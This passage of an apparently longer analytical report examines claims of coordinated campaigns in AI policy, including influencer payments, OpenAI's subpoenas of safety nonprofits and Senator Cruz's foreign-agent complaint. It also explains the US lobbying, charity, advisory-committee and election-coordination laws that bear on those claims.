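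Coxon had said he was not working with any outside organization. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that his interviews were being booked by DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates. One source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares, another well-known advocate, in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. This account would be better evidence if someone confirmed it, but Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, treated it as proof that Coxon's denial was false.

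Hiring a publicist after his posts became famous would show nothing about how Coxon came to write them, though it could make a later denial untrue. If the firm was booking Soares before September 8, that would mean someone there knew the date and planned around it. Dated emails to television producers could settle the timing, but that would still leave open who was paying DEY. and whether anyone had influenced what Coxon wrote.

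Public opinion may also explain Coxon's success. Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google in 2023 and the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI in 2024 came before there was much public hostility to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that three separate trackers showed opinion on data centers shifting to majority opposition in February and March 2026, months before Coxon resigned. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thought that the July incident and advances in AI had dried the ground, and that Coxon had no idea what would happen. A receptive public does not rule out planning, but it makes a plan less necessary to explain Coxon's success.

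Model Republic studied the campaign against Coxon and other safety advocates. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He grouped their posts under nine arguments, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult," that AI safety belongs to the "woke left," and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Posts making each argument increased sharply after Coxon resigned and Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Johnston attributed much of the activity to accounts connected with the White House, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Andreessen Horowitz.

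Johnston acknowledged that some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry and that a few were on the left. He also called some other commentators' links uncertain and accepted that well-funded safety groups deserved skepticism. He concluded that the accusation of a coordinated campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets." However, he searched only for people who attack AI safety and did not count everyone who discussed Coxon, so his method cannot show what share of the reaction came from industry allies. His evidence from timing also has the same weakness as Wang's.

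### Similar messages and common authors

A single public event can make hundreds of people say much the same thing on the same day. Suppose that 1,000 people regularly comment on AI, and that on an ordinary day 2 percent of them criticize effective altruism, which makes 20 critics. After a resignation that millions of people have read about, 30 percent do so:

1,000 × 0.30 = 300 critics.

Posts could increase fifteenfold overnight without any of the people posting having contacted each other. Shared phrases add only a little evidence of coordination, because people on social media constantly copy phrases they like. Safety advocates may likewise all call for a slowdown after a frightening incident without having coordinated.

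Two Model Republic investigations show the difference between weak and strong evidence. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston 2026) described suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China. The similarity was a good reason to investigate, but the influencers could have been copying one another. In November, Philip Dowdell reported in Model Republic on links that more than 80 influencers had shared. The links passed through a tracking address that identified both the influencer and the campaign, and many arrived with a label naming Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. An archived copy of the firm's terms promised creators fees for "conversions," which can include clicks and sign-ups. One influencer who had posted more than 100 such links also advertised for others to join.

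This is strong evidence of payment, and some of it also concerns timing. Urban Legend's first link to an article praising Nvidia's chip sales to China appeared within two and a half hours of its publication. The evidence about who the clients were is weaker. Only one post both disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Most of the roughly two dozen AI campaigns attacked AI companies as "woke" or supported the industry or the administration's chip policy, but three promoted articles that were cautious about AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

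A draft that one group wrote and others published nearly word for word would be even better evidence, especially with a message telling them when to post. SM4's sample scripts come close, since they include both a price and the wording. For the Stanford Review's accusation, the equivalent would be an email in which the organizers of *Pacing the Frontier* arranged the date with Lieu's office or with Coxon. For Johnston's, it would be a list of talking points that Leading the Future or the White House had sent to the accounts in his study.

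Fake accounts are an exception, because one operator writes what appear to be many people's opinions. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traced thousands of posts supporting Nvidia and its chief executive to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Identifying the operator does not establish who hired it. The posts served Nvidia's interests, but a shared interest does not prove that Nvidia paid for them, any more than it proves payment by Moskovitz.

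## A foreign-agent complaint and OpenAI's subpoenas

Leaks and grant databases contain only what somebody chose to release, but a formal demand for records can obtain unreleased documents, including letters between donors and grantees that might settle whether they coordinated. In November 2024 Senator Cruz, who had already written to four agencies and RAND, asked the Justice Department about a British nonprofit. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal orders to produce documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it.

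### Who counts as a foreign agent

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires anyone who seeks to influence American policy in the United States as the agent of a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department and disclose the relationship, the activities and the money. It does not forbid foreigners to influence policy. A foreign principal can be a government or a private organization based abroad. An agent is someone who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of the principal. Political activities include anything a person expects or intends to influence American officials, or any section of the public, on policy.

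Cruz's letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), argued that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) should have registered as a foreign agent. He could easily show that the Centre engaged in political activities. It had answered federal requests for comment on AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and sent staff to lobby in Washington. The week of the letter, it was hosting a conference in San Francisco with the UK AI Safety Institute, a British government body. Cruz found the comments, the forum and the lobbying in the Centre's own annual report, so it is hard to argue that the Centre hid them.

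It is much less clear whose agent the Centre was. Cruz wrote that it qualified as a "principal of a foreign agent," which mistakenly reverses the Act's wording. The Act requires agents, not principals, to register, so if the Centre was the principal, Cruz needed to identify someone else as its agent.

In *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, Capeloto (2024) took Cruz to mean that the Centre was an agent because foreigners controlled its American branch. Cruz had called the branch a "shell subsidiary" with a "virtual office" and pointed out that the Centre's leaders lived in Britain. A parent organization usually controls its subsidiary, but on that theory the branch would have to register, or perhaps the employees who lobbied in Washington. If the branch was only a shell, it may not have lobbied anyone.

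Cruz could also have meant that the Centre was working for the British government. His evidence was the conference and some joint research with the UK institute, which show cooperation but not control. The Act's term "request" is broad, so a message from British officials asking the Centre to promote a policy in Washington would have been strong evidence, but Cruz cited none. He quoted part of the Act about organizations that a foreign principal finances "in whole or in major part," but gave no figures for the Centre's income. In the full text, those words concern people who take orders from a foreign-funded organization, so foreign money alone does not make its recipient an agent.

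Cruz added that the Centre seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy," because its website listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI, but this has no bearing on whether it had to register.

### Exemptions and replies

The Act's exemptions matter only if someone was an agent in the first place. One exemption covers scholarly and scientific work, but Cruz argued that it applies only to agents who do nothing else. He cited a 2023 opinion in which the Justice Department advised that any political activity would forfeit it. If he was right, the Centre's lobbying ruled the exemption out. He asserted that no other exemption applied but did not discuss any, including the one for some agents of private foreign organizations who register under the ordinary lobbying law instead.

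The Centre told FedScoop that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*). It did not say whether it thought it had to register. Cruz had asked the department to provide, by December 12, any registration by the Centre, its correspondence with the Centre since January 2023, and communications with foreign organizations about a departmental AI project. The department had not responded when FedScoop published its article.

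Capeloto expected the department to pay more attention to foreign-funded AI advocacy in the following year. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas later asked the department to investigate a different set of groups under the same law. Fox News reported that the left-wing activists Jodie Evans and Neville Roy Singham support these groups, which protest against data centers and AI development. An inquiry into these groups would reveal little about the organizations that Moskovitz funds.

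### What OpenAI demanded

OpenAI's subpoenas arose from Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move from a nonprofit structure toward a for-profit one. Musk had also offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February 2025. OpenAI said he had tried to enlist Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who did not join the bid, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk’s lawyers try to stop OpenAI from obtaining bid documents from Meta* (2025). Several nonprofits also opposed the restructuring, and OpenAI suspected that Musk or another competitor was backing them.

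One of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed was Encode, which had three full-time employees. It had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had worked on SB 53, the AI safety law that California passed in 2025. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that in August a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers and that this one had called ahead.

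Kwon published the list of demands to show that they were about Musk. The blogger thezvi transcribed all nine in *OpenAI #15*, and the table groups them by subject.

| Records OpenAI wanted from Encode | Limited to Musk, his bid or other named parties? |
|---|---|
| Musk's part in founding Encode, his donations to it, and his part in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| Coordination or communications about OpenAI or the lawsuit with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute | Yes |
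| Musk's bid and any other attempt to buy OpenAI | Partly |
| Every source of Encode's funding, with amounts and dates | No |
| Everything about OpenAI's governance and structure | No |
| Everything about SB 53 | No, though it mentioned Musk |

The Midas Project had not joined the lawsuit, but it had organized an open letter about the restructuring that drew more than 10,000 signatures. OpenAI sent separate subpoenas to the organization and to Tyler Johnston, its founder and only employee. Both asked for the identities of all the group's funders and everything it had about OpenAI's governance. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), that would have included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston later investigated the industry's online campaigns for Model Republic, and his dispute with OpenAI is relevant to his articles about the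 company's allies.

Field listed five other recipients: the Future of Life Institute, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the San Francisco Foundation.

### OpenAI's reasons

Kwon found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk. He wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with anyone who had a "commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI." He gave a similar reason for subpoenaing the Midas Project, which he called newly formed. But a safety group could oppose the restructuring unprompted, out of fear that a for-profit OpenAI would be less cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI did not receive a subpoena, said that many safety advocates were also critical of Musk's own AI company, xAI (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks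 the AI safety advocates*).

OpenAI was also suspicious of the funders at the center of Politico's 2023 reporting. One of its attorneys, Ann O'Leary, told the San Francisco Standard that the company wanted to identify funders who "hold direct equity stakes in competitors." According to Futurism's account of the interview, these might include Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, both investors in Anthropic. None of the nine requests to Encode named either man, but a complete list of Encode's funders would have shown any direct gifts from them.

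Such gifts would be relevant to the accusation of private gain, but much less so to Musk's lawsuit. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how even secret funding from Musk would be relevant to the case.

### What the recipients produced

Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that its staff had never spoken to him. Encode formally refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI had not replied. Kwon gave much the same account, writing that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that the period for collecting evidence was over. Encode's denial answers the questions about Musk but does not identify the group's donors.

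Johnston did not hand over everything OpenAI wanted either. He pointed out that the Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so if Musk was paying for it, "he'd have to be very thrifty." The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

The Future of Life Institute differs from the other groups because a foundation that Musk finances has supported it, which gave OpenAI a factual reason to ask about the institute. But that support does not show that Musk influenced the other groups or asked the institute to oppose the restructuring.

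In August 2025 a judge who had let OpenAI investigate Musk's bid began to reconsider after "having seen the scope" of its demands, Field reported. By August 29 a federal magistrate judge had blocked further inquiries into the bid and Meta's role in it until a later stage, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). Musk's lawyers had argued that OpenAI already had documents about the bid from him and xAI. These decisions support the complaint that OpenAI was asking for too much, but they did not determine what Encode or the Midas Project had to produce.

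Musk lost the case in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its original commitments (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict therefore does not settle whether the nonprofits' objections to the restructuring were right, or who paid for their campaigns.

### Legitimate questions and intimidation

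Encode had chosen to take part in the lawsuit, so OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk had paid for its support. Even thezvi, who called the subpoenas "lawfare," did not object to the request for records of Musk's donations. Calvin and Johnston said they would have had no trouble answering questions about Musk. OpenAI could have asked each group for a sworn statement about any funding from or contact with Musk or Meta, and demanded more only if it had reason to doubt the statement.

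The request about SB 53 is the hardest to defend. It would have shown OpenAI which legislators and former employees Encode had talked to while the bill was still before the legislature. OpenAI was urging Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies as compliant with the bill if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed the bill, only suggested ways to make it consistent with other rules. OpenAI also reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for everything it had about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring.

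Kwon answered that requests for "all" documents are standard, and that lawyers on each side then negotiate a narrower request. Such disputes often go that way, but a small nonprofit needs a lawyer before it can negotiate. Encode found one who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said that every insurer he approached for legal coverage afterward turned him down, at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Grimmelmann suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

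Given these costs, the subpoenas could discourage criticism, whatever OpenAI intended. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted would talk only anonymously because they feared retaliation against their groups. Some of Politico's sources in 2023 had asked for anonymity because they feared funders linked to effective altruism. If those sources' fear is evidence of a donor's power, the nonprofit leaders' fear is also evidence of OpenAI's. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and warned against becoming "a frightening power."

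It is harder to prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate the groups. Calvin and Johnston inferred this from the breadth and timing of the demands, without any internal message from OpenAI. Critics of the safety movement make the same kind of inference when they treat well-timed warnings about AI as evidence of a plan. OpenAI's lawyers may have wanted to frighten small opponents, or they may have written the broadest request they could and expected to negotiate it down. Either way, the subpoenas placed a heavy burden on groups with very few staff.

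Cruz's inquiry was easier on its target because he asked the Justice Department for its records rather than asking the Centre for its files. It was still harmful, because the committee announced it under the headline *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* when he was about to become the committee's chairman. Congress has a legitimate interest in whether foreign governments are secretly directing advocacy in Washington. Cruz would have served that interest better by identifying the suspected principal and asking for evidence of its instructions or payments.

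### What the lack of findings proves

In October 2025 Kwon wrote that OpenAI was "still" curious to know whether Encode was working with its competitors. If OpenAI had found a payment from Musk to Encode by then, he would have had good reason to announce it. OpenAI continued to accuse Musk himself, and in an April 2026 letter it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior," according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described a coordinated effort by Musk and Zuckerberg, and California's attorney general said his office was reviewing the letter, ArcaMax reported. Even if Musk and Zuckerberg were coordinating, that would not show that Encode or the Midas Project was involved.

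How much a failure to find evidence should count depends on how likely the search was to find it. Take a reader who puts the chance of secret coordination between Musk and a nonprofit at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. If the nonprofit hands over all its correspondence, and such a search would expose real coordination 80 percent of the time, finding nothing changes the odds to

1/4 × 0.20 = 0.05, a probability of about 5 percent.

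If the nonprofit refuses, and the inquiry has only a 10 percent chance of exposing real coordination by other means, finding nothing changes them to

1/4 × 0.90 = 0.225, a probability of about 18 percent.

The numbers are invented, but OpenAI's inquiry into Encode was much closer to the second case. Encode's refusal is not evidence of guilt either, since an innocent group would also want to protect its donors and sources.

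Similar caution applies to the complaint about the Centre. From January 2025 Cruz chaired the committee and Trump appointees ran the Justice Department, so neither had an obvious political reason to protect the Centre. If officials examined the Centre's records and dropped the matter, that would count substantially in its favor. If they never opened an inquiry, that would be weak evidence, because prosecutors ignore many requests from senators.

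Even a full answer to either inquiry would have left most of the accusation against the network untested. Cruz was looking for evidence of foreign control, and OpenAI mainly for links to Musk and Meta. Neither asked for the correspondence between Open Philanthropy and the American think tanks it funded.

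## What American law permits and forbids

Even if Cruz or OpenAI had obtained letters proving that safety groups planned their work together, the letters would probably not have shown that anyone broke the law. No federal statute forbids organizations from agreeing on a policy and pressing the government for it together, and the First Amendment protects most of what such an alliance does. Federal law does require some advocates to disclose their spending, limit lobbying by tax-exempt groups, and regulate how officials take advice and how outside groups deal with candidates. Whether an act was unlawful often depends on details that news reports omit, such as how many hours an employee worked or what a donor and a grantee agreed to.

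### Petitioning together, and in private

The leading case on joint campaigns involved deception much like what critics allege against Humans First. Eastern railroads hired a public relations firm to turn the public and lawmakers against the trucking industry, and the firm produced material that seemed to come from independent citizens and civic groups. Truckers sued under antitrust law, but the Supreme Court ruled for the railroads in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). It held that antitrust law does not apply to joint attempts to persuade the government to act, even when the participants want to hurt their competitors and mislead the public about who is speaking.

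*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same rule to lobbying of executive officials. A small coal company accused the miners' union and the large coal companies of persuading the Labor Department to set a minimum wage that small companies could not afford. The Court held that such joint efforts do not violate antitrust law even if their purpose is to eliminate competition. David Sacks makes a very similar charge when he accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. Even if Anthropic did ask for rules to burden smaller rivals, the request would be lawful.

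The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects requests to the government from antitrust liability, so AI companies may jointly ask Congress to slow AI development. It does not cover private deals, so antitrust law could still apply if the companies agreed among themselves to delay their products. It also does not protect a "sham," in which a company uses a government process only to harass a rival and does not care about the outcome.

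The Constitution also protects some secrecy. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership lists of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), and a state court fined the group $100,000 for contempt when it refused. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the association, which had shown that members lost jobs and faced threats when identified. Federal courts have since applied similar reasoning to demands in private lawsuits, so a nonprofit that receives a subpoena for its donors' names or internal strategy can raise a constitutional objection.

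*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) went further. California required charities to file forms naming their largest donors. The forms were supposed to be confidential, but the state had accidentally posted almost 2,000 of them online. By six votes to three, the Court struck down the requirement for all charities, not just those whose donors could prove a risk of reprisals. The state had a real interest in preventing fraud, but it rarely used the forms for that and could have requested them only when it suspected fraud. The foundation that brought the case was part of Charles Koch's political network, which later joined the campaign against strict AI rules, but the ruling equally protects donors to AI safety groups.

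Neither decision gives donors a general right to anonymity. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954) the Court read an earlier lobbying law narrowly and upheld it, accepting that Congress may want to know "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much." Congress can therefore demand disclosure from people paid to influence legislation, even though a state cannot collect every charity's donor list in case it proves useful.

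### Who has to register as a lobbyist

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 replaced the law at issue in *Harriss*. The U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, a page that reproduces part of the Act, defines a lobbyist as someone paid to make more than one "lobbying contact" for a client and who spends at least 20 percent of their time working for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A group whose own staff lobby for it counts as its own client. A lobbying contact is an oral or written message to certain officials about legislation, regulations, executive orders or other federal policy. These officials include members of Congress, their staff, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, and the most senior agency officials.

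An organization with such an employee must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, according to the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) of the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House. The threshold for a lobbying firm is $3,500 in income from one client. In 2023, when Jeff Alstott circulated his licensing proposal, the thresholds were $14,000 and $3,000.

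Alstott's email easily satisfied the part of the test about contacts, provided that he was writing on RAND's behalf. His remark that the document was "not a RAND report" leaves some doubt about that. The test of time is harder to meet. A full-time employee works about 520 hours in three months, so the threshold is

520 × 0.20 = 104 hours, or 13 working days.

Time spent writing the proposal would count as lobbying if Alstott already intended to send it to officials, but not if he wrote it as research and decided to share it later. At an assumed $100 an hour, 104 hours would cost $10,400, which is below the 2023 threshold, though other lobbying expenses that quarter could have put RAND over it.

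The same person must meet both parts of the test. In the guidance's example, one lawyer at a firm contacts officials but spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying. Another spends 25 percent but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, whatever the client pays. A think tank could divide its work the same way without intending to avoid disclosure, since senior staff often meet officials while junior staff do the research.

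Published articles, such as Jason Matheny's in the Washington Post, and testimony to Congress are also outside the Act because it does not treat them as lobbying contacts. So are appeals to the public. If a group plans a campaign that includes both lobbying and advertisements telling citizens to contact their representatives, it must report the cost of writing the plan but not the cost of the advertisements. *Harriss* suggests that Congress could require more, because the Court read the older law as covering an "artificially stimulated letter campaign."

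The exception most relevant to RAND covers written replies to an official's request for "specific information," so the dispute over whether RAND was only answering requests matters legally. Unsolicited draft text for an executive order would be a lobbying contact. A question about where to set a computing threshold would fit the exception well, but a question about what the order should contain might not be specific enough.

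RAND may have had another way to avoid reporting its work as lobbying. The Act lets charities that report their lobbying under a particular tax rule use the tax law's definition of lobbying when they deal with the executive branch. The Internal Revenue Service explained in a 2004 information letter that this definition covers only attempts to influence legislative bodies. A charity using it could help draft an executive order without reporting any of the work as lobbying.

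The Act allows organizations to coordinate their lobbying freely, but they must count that work toward their totals because the definition of lobbying activities includes "coordination with the lobbying activities of others." If another organization contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter to a registered group's lobbying and also takes an active part in planning or supervising it, the group must normally disclose that organization's name. Designing strategy or helping to choose lobbyists counts as active participation, but giving money, receiving reports or attending general meetings does not.

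This is nearly the same as the distinction between selection and direction. A group that lobbied with Open Philanthropy's support had to name it in a lobbying report only if Open Philanthropy paid for the lobbying and helped to plan it. Even then, the group did not have to name Open Philanthropy if its website already listed it as a contributor, unless Open Philanthropy had substantial control, which the guidance sets at about 20 percent.

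Anyone who knowingly breaks the Act risks a civil fine of up to $200,000. A person who does so "knowingly and corruptly" can go to prison for up to five years.

### Limits on charities and foundations

Most think tanks in the network are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts but restricts lobbying. A charity can choose to have the IRS judge its lobbying by a fixed spending limit instead of a vague rule against "substantial" lobbying. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the rates, which fall as the charity's spending rises. For a charity that spends $2 million a year on its exempt purposes, the limit is $250,000:

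| Part of the charity's spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2 million | | $250,000 |

The charity can spend no more than a quarter of this limit, or $62,500, on appeals to the public, according to Political Law Briefing (2026). If it spent $300,000 on lobbying in a year, all of it on direct contact with legislators, it would owe a 25 percent tax on the $50,000 above the limit, or $12,500. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying averaged more than 150 percent of the limit over four years, according to IRS instructions for reporting lobbying.

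No charity's lobbying limit can exceed $1 million, which favors many small groups over one large one. Ten separate charities that each spend $2 million a year can spend a total of $2.5 million on lobbying, while a single charity that spends $20 million can spend only $1 million. The tax code therefore makes charities share one limit if one charity's rules bind it to another's decisions on legislation, or if one has enough votes on the other's board to control those decisions. Charities that only have a donor in common keep separate limits.

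Much of a think tank's work does not count toward the lobbying limit. A report can recommend a law and still qualify as nonpartisan analysis if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. Groups that want to lobby more can set up a separate organization under section 501(c)(4), as the Center for AI Safety did. Such organizations may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as election work is not their main activity, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). Charities may not take part in election campaigns, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022).

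Private foundations such as Good Ventures face stricter rules, because one family or company usually supplies and controls their money. A foundation that pays for lobbying owes a 20 percent tax on the amount, and a much larger one if it does not correct the mistake. It may still give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying through any oral or written agreement. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that it lobbies a state legislature on mental health. The foundation does not earmark its grant, so it owes no tax even if the charity later spends the money on that lobbying.

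A foundation that funds a specific project must also look at the project's budget. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), a charity plans a $200,000 project that includes $20,000 of lobbying. A foundation can safely give up to $180,000. If it pays for the whole project, it owes tax on the last $20,000. In another example, a foundation tells the charity to use $20,000 of the grant to hire a particular person to lobby, and that $20,000 is taxable.

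Under these rules, the charity decides whether to lobby, and the foundation owes tax if the foundation makes that decision instead. The rules can seem artificial, since a general grant frees the charity's other money for lobbying. But if foundations could support only groups that never lobbied, they would have to avoid most charities with an interest in public policy.

These rules also affect how to read the grant records. A foundation's lawyers will prefer unrestricted gifts, such as those that Matheny could spend at his discretion, and will keep any instruction to lobby out of the agreement. Because donors have this legal reason to omit such an instruction, its absence is weaker evidence that the grantee is independent. Nor is it evidence of a secret instruction, because a donor who didn't want to direct anyone would use the same wording.

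The foundation rules apply only to legislation, so Good Ventures could have paid for advice on the 2023 executive order without owing this tax. The rules also do not apply to Moskovitz's own money, which he can spend on lobbying if he gives up the tax deduction.

### Private advice and Cheney's energy task force

Critics object that RAND helped with the executive order in private, a kind of problem Congress addressed in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) defines an advisory committee as a committee, panel, task force or similar group that the president or an agency establishes or uses to get advice. Such a committee must announce its meetings, hold most of them in public and release its papers. It must also have a fair balance of viewpoints. If the White House had used an advisory committee for the order, that requirement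 would have helped researchers who study AI's present harms. The Act does not apply to groups that advise Congress, so it did not cover the Senate's closed AI forums.

Committees made up entirely of federal employees are exempt, and a dispute over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force tested that exemption. President George W. Bush created the task force in January 2001 and appointed only federal officials. Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued for its records, alleging that energy executives had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. A 1993 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington supported this theory, and a trial judge let the groups start gathering evidence. The Supreme Court called their demands too broad in 2004 and sent the case back to the appeals court.

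The appeals court then ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case. Judge Randolph (2005), in *In re Cheney*, wrote that an outsider belongs to a presidential committee only if the president gives that person a vote or, where the committee works by consensus, a veto. An outsider could attend meetings, make an important presentation and persuade everyone present without becoming a member. Randolph compared such outsiders to congressional aides, who can have great influence but are not committee members. The court adopted this strict reading partly because the president needs to seek advice in confidence.

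A January 2026 ruling shows what the Act does forbid. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright secretly arranged for five critics of mainstream climate science to write a report, which the administration used to justify repealing a key finding on greenhouse gases. Judge William Young held that the group was an advisory committee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). Emails quoted in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) show officials giving the five their assignment and discussing deadlines. The fund was one of the plaintiffs, so it had reason to choose damaging emails, but the judgment doesn't depend on its description.

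RAND's reported work looks much more like the outside help in the Cheney case. RAND existed long before the order, and the White House did not run it. In 1989, the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover an American Bar Association committee that the Justice Department consulted about possible judges (*Public Citizen v. Department of Justice*). The advisory committee rules in force in 2023 exempted meetings at which officials sought people's individual advice rather than a group's (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). The current version, eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), includes meetings with existing advocacy groups that already have views to share among its exemptions.

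Bruce Reed's regular meetings on AI brought together senior federal officials. Even if RAND staff had attended and supplied most of the text for section 4, they would not have become members unless they had a vote or a veto. The Act would have applied if the White House had assembled outside experts, met with them regularly and asked them for joint recommendations. No published account describes such a panel, but the list of meetings that Cruz requested from RAND could have revealed one. Any violation would have been the White House's, because the Act places its duties on the government and not on its advisers.

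### Coordination with candidates

"Coordination" can be illegal under election law, which may be why the word sounds so damaging when critics apply it to policy groups. The Federal Election Commission uses a three-part test for advertisements and other public messages. First, someone other than the candidate must pay for the message. Second, the message must be of a certain kind, such as one that urges people to vote for or against a candidate, or that names a House or Senate candidate to voters in the relevant state or district within 90 days of the election. Third, there must be a certain kind of contact, such as the campaign suggesting the message, helping to decide its content or timing, or having substantial discussions about it with the sponsor. Using inside information from a shared consultant or a recent campaign employee can also satisfy this part.

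If a message meets all three parts, the law treats its cost as a contribution to the candidate. Individuals could give a candidate only $3,500 per election in 2026, and super PACs may not contribute to candidates at all. Public First's spending in support of Alex Bores was therefore lawful only if the group did not plan its advertisements with his campaign. Think Big, likewise, could not plan its advertisements with his opponents.

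The coordination rule exists because a donor could otherwise evade the contribution limits by paying for whatever a candidate wanted, and might expect a favor in return. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court reasoned that truly independent spending carries less of this danger. Two nonprofits that plan an open letter together give nothing to a candidate, so the rule does not apply to them. Two super PACs may divide races between themselves as long as neither plans with a campaign. An issue group may discuss a bill with a legislator who is running for reelection, but it could break the rule if the conversation turned to campaign advertisements.

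### Which reported acts could be unlawful

Very few of the acts critics have reported would break these laws, even if every factual claim about them were true. The table shows what else an investigator would have to prove.

| Reported act | What would break the rules |
|---|---|
| Alstott sent a licensing plan to about 40 congressional staffers | He acted for RAND and met the test of time, and RAND passed the spending threshold without registering |
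| RAND gave the White House draft text for the executive order | The same, if RAND offered the text unasked and was not using the tax definition of lobbying |
| Good Ventures gave money to groups that lobby | An agreement that its grants would pay for lobbying, combined with a failure to pay the tax |
| Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations | The arrangement hid recipients that the committee had to report |
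| Organizers of *Pacing the Frontier* planned with Representative Ted Lieu's office or Jacob Coxon | Nothing in these laws, apart from any duty to register as lobbyists |
| Humans First did not publicize its founders' jobs, and an agency's offer to influencers did not disclose its client | Nothing in these laws, if the messages were about policy and not candidates |

The complaint about Leading the Future is unusual because it alleges a specific violation. Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as their donors. But the commission has often let committees report a payment to a main contractor without listing subcontractors, so the outcome would depend on whether the Delaware companies did real work or only passed the money on.

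Each chamber's ethics rules govern its congressional fellowships. If a fellow worked on a subject that the funder's interests should have ruled out, the supervising senator or representative would be responsible. The donor would not have committed a crime by paying the salary. Cruz's foreign-agent complaint concerns a possible crime, but it lacked the required evidence of orders or requests from a foreign principal.

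Several lawful acts still deserve criticism. Alstott's request for privacy gave people who disagreed with his proposal little chance to respond while congressional staff were reading it. Neither the founders of Humans First nor the marketing agency for Build American AI were open about who was behind their messages. The *Noerr* decision protected the railroads from an antitrust suit over similar behavior, but that behavior was still dishonest.

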